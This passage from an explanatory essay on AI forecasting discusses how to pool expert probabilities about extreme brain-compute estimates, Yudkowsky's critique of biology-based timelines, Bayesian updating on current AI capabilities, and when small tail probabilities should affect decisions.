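A forecaster could instead ask several experts and combine their probabilities. The simplest method, linear pooling, is to average them. Logarithmic pooling averages the logarithms of the odds, where the odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Suppose nine sceptics and one defender each give a probability that the brain's tasks require 10^27 FLOP/s:

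| Each sceptic | Defender | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 1.1% | 0.16% |
| 0.0001% | 10% | 1.0% | 0.0003% |
| 0 | 10% | 1.0% | 0 |

When the sceptics become a thousand times more confident, the linear pool barely changes, but the logarithmic pool falls by a factor of about 500. If even one expert assigns a probability of zero, the logarithmic pool is also zero. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls this the "veto effect".

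*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) says that logarithmic pooling typically performs better on real-world data, perhaps because it gives more weight to low probabilities. However, probabilities of one in a million are almost impossible to check against a track record. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the simple average, using the example of two experts who say 1% and 10% when you don't know which to trust. The choice of method matters little in that example, since the simple average is 5.5% and logarithmic pooling gives 3.2%. It matters far more when experts differ by several orders of magnitude, as they do about microtubules.

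Neither method is fully consistent. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) explains that when new evidence arrives, linear pooling can give a different answer if each expert updates before pooling than if the forecaster pools first and then updates. Logarithmic pooling avoids that problem, but pooling the probabilities of "more than 10^27 FLOP/s" and "not computable" separately and adding the results can give a different total from pooling the probability that either is true.

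Averaging probabilities makes more sense than logarithmic pooling for the microtubule claims. The sceptics and the defender start from incompatible accounts of what happens inside a neuron, so the forecaster's main uncertainty is whose account is right. Logarithmic pooling would also use the sceptics' tiny probabilities without adjusting for the chance of a mistake, which those probabilities usually leave out.

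The average should, however, weight each expert's account by how well the evidence supports it. With equal weights, anyone could raise the result by inviting more defenders. Suppose the sceptics say 0.12%, after allowing for mistakes, and the defender says 10%. Giving the defender's account a weight of 1% then produces a tail of about 0.2%, and a weight of 10% produces about 1.1%. The 10% weight is generous, since no experiment has shown a tubulin computing anything.

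### Yudkowsky's case against biological estimates

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, thinks forecasters should discard all estimates of brain compute, not just the extreme ones. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imagined dialogue with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others, he points out that the brain uses about 20 watts, yet nobody predicts that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and chips obviously use energy differently. He argues that they also use computation differently, and that people take the compute comparison more seriously only because they know less about how each uses computation.

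In his view, the amount of computing that AI needs depends mainly on how much its designers know. That amount falls as their knowledge grows, while available computing rises, and human-level AI becomes possible when the two meet. The brain is a single data point about what evolution needed with its own strange methods, and it can't show how much computing engineers will need in a given year.

Yudkowsky believes that a well-designed machine could match a person with fewer operations than the brain puts to use. Neurons are slow, typically firing at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to work on many things in parallel. A fast processor can imitate slow parallel ones by doing their jobs in turn, but slow processors can't always imitate a fast one, because some steps depend on the results of others. Synapses are also noisy, and precise parts can do the work of noisy ones more easily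 than the reverse.

One character in the dialogue asks how anyone can know that AI won't have to simulate the brain "neurotransmitter-by-neurotransmitter". Yudkowsky answers that this is conceivable but not at all likely, since every one of those molecular events would have to be useful and impossible to simplify. He finds it more plausible that changes in a neuron's proteins matter more than researchers think. That would be an ordinary surprise, whereas needing to simulate every neurotransmitter would mean evolution had found an almost perfectly efficient design. The extreme estimates based on microtubules have the same problem, because they require that nothing using less compute could replace the tubulin switches.

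The same character says that anyone who might be wrong should adopt a wider distribution with a later median. Yudkowsky replies with a forecast whose median is 50,000 years away. Although extremely wide, it implies with great confidence, about 99%, that AI will not arrive in the next thousand years. Spreading probability over high values always takes it away from low ones. This is a useful warning for anyone who applies the formula from Ord and colleagues. A mistake in the case against 10^28 is a reason to consider all the alternatives, including much lower figures. Yudkowsky imagines a future textbook that explains how to run human-level AI on a home computer from 1995. A forecaster who put 1% on something like that and 1% on 10^28 would leave the median where it was.

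Open Philanthropy's side in the dialogue asks whether a brain-based estimate gives at least a soft upper bound. Yudkowsky says it does only if the imagined design would work, and he suspected that larger versions of the language models of the time would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, a 2020 model. The 2026 retrospective disagrees with him about the method, saying that progress since 2020 came largely from more computing and that no new paradigm had made the calculation irrelevant. Cotra's date was too late mainly because she expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, and they improved by about 200%. When John Crox put updated growth figures into a 2023 revision of her model, the predicted date moved to 2030.

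The retrospective also found that Cotra's highest and lowest biological estimates roughly cancelled out. Keeping only the most plausible estimate, based on a human brain working on tasks that take hours to days, would hardly have changed her forecast. So even forecasters who reject Yudkowsky's conclusion have reason to spend more time on algorithmic progress than on the highest estimates of brain compute.

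### AI performance as evidence

If the extreme estimates are right, computers with far less than 10^27 FLOP/s will fail at some of the things people do. Computers in 2026 have far less. El Capitan, which leads the benchmark for less precise arithmetic at 1.67 × 10^19 operations a second, would need 19 years to do what a machine with 10^28 FLOP/s does in one second. That machine could do the roughly 10^23 FLOPs used to train GPT-3 in a hundred-thousandth of a second.

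Yet AI systems already hold conversations, write software and solve difficult mathematical problems. According to the retrospective, they can do most tasks that take people seconds, and the length of task they can manage has grown to hours and is approaching a day. Its figures come from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems.

To use this as evidence, a forecaster asks how likely it was under each hypothesis. The ratio of the two likelihoods is the Bayes factor. The answer depends on which tasks are supposed to need the microtubules, so it helps to divide a 1% tail into two equal parts. In the broad version, most demanding mental work needs 10^27 FLOP/s or more. In the narrow version, only a few abilities do, and AI has not yet reached them. Suppose the likelihoods are as follows:

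| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of AI this capable by 2026 | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme requirement | 99% | 30% | 99.7% |
| Broad version | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.005% |
| Narrow version | 0.5% | 20% | 0.34% |

Each figure in the last column is the starting probability multiplied by its likelihood, then divided by the sum of the three products. The likelihood for "no extreme requirement" is only 30% because developers could have had enough computing and still not found the right software. The Bayes factor is 30/0.3 = 100 against the broad version and 30/20 = 1.5 against the narrow one. The combined probability of the two versions falls from 1% to about 0.3%. With the same likelihoods, a defender who started at 10%, split equally between the two versions, would end at 3.6%.

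Nearly all of the remaining probability belongs to the narrow version, in which AI can do everything except a few special tasks. This version also has the least effect on a forecast, because such an AI could still change the economy or automate much of scientific research. A forecaster can't know how much the exceptions matter unless the version's supporters name the tasks.

A forecaster should not apply a new factor of 100 for each thing AI learns to do. Systems that write software and systems that converse use similar methods, so success at one makes success at the other less surprising under any hypothesis. She should also check whether her starting probability already reflects what she knew about AI. Someone who chose 1% in 2026 with these systems in mind has already made most of the update.

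If a machine can learn to produce the results without repeating the brain's computation, then there is a method that needs less compute, and the tail depends on the assumption that no such method exists. A defender could object, as with mathematics, that AI systems learned from people's work, but the method would still need less compute.

### The reply that the subject is consciousness

Defenders of quantum-brain theories often say that clever software is no evidence against the theories, because the theories try to explain experience. In *Who thinks quantum computing will be necessary for AI?*, an online discussion, one commenter suggests that quantum processes might be necessary for consciousness but unimportant for intelligence in general. The philosopher David Pearce similarly argues that ordinary computers are and will remain "insentient zombies", which have no experience however they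 behave. He thinks quantum coherence joins separate neural events into a single experience, and he predicts that measurements of the brain on timescales shorter than a trillionth of a second will reveal this coherence.

Another commenter asks Pearce whether he would change his mind if an ordinary computer simulation behaved exactly like the worm *C. elegans*. He answers that the worm has no unified experience either, and that ordinary computers can model it well enough. That kind of result therefore wouldn't refute his theory, and neither would most of what AI systems do.

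Defenders of the theory can fairly reply that AI's achievements are irrelevant to it, but then they can't also use the theory to predict that human-level AI is far away.

Penrose's claim about understanding bears on the forecast because he expects understanding to affect what people can do. But if a machine could do everything that a person who understands can do, without understanding any of it, a forecaster could treat understanding the same way as consciousness.

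### When a small tail still matters

A tail of 0.3% or even 1% would not change most decisions about AI. Suppose a government is considering safety measures that will help only if human-level AI arrives within 20 years. A 1% chance that it can't arrive by the present route lowers the expected benefit by about 1%, which is much less than the uncertainty about whether the measures will work.

The small chance of an enormous compute requirement doesn't justify waiting, either. The 2026 retrospective describes the common mistake of noticing that a forecast is uncertain and concluding that everything will be fine. The bell curve in this section puts 16% of its probability below 10^13 FLOP/s, so anyone reassured by a 1% chance of an enormous requirement has much more reason to worry about a small one.

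A small chance that the extreme estimates are right matters when being wrong would be very costly and a modest expense could reduce the risk. Suppose a $2 million experiment has a 0.1% chance of showing that a $10 billion computing project can't achieve its purpose, early enough to save the money. The expected saving is $10 million, so the experiment is worth doing. But this reasoning applies only if the result could change the investors' plans, and another demonstration that microtubules emit light efficiently would not.

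Ord and colleagues add a useful test for very small probabilities, which can affect a decision only if they favour one option over another. Dropping a pencil might somehow destroy the world, but so might not dropping it, and with no plausible mechanism for either, the two possibilities cancel out. The chance that AI needs 10^28 FLOP/s slightly favours research into very different kinds of hardware, but the much larger chance that today's chips will stop improving also favours that research.

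The theories about consciousness matter most to people whose choices depend on whether a machine has experiences. Someone who hopes to survive as a brain emulation could lose everything if the emulation copied her behaviour perfectly but had no inner life, and even a 1% chance of that might affect her decision. She needs to know how likely it is that experience depends on something in microtubules that her emulation would lack, and she can't work that out from any estimate of brain compute.
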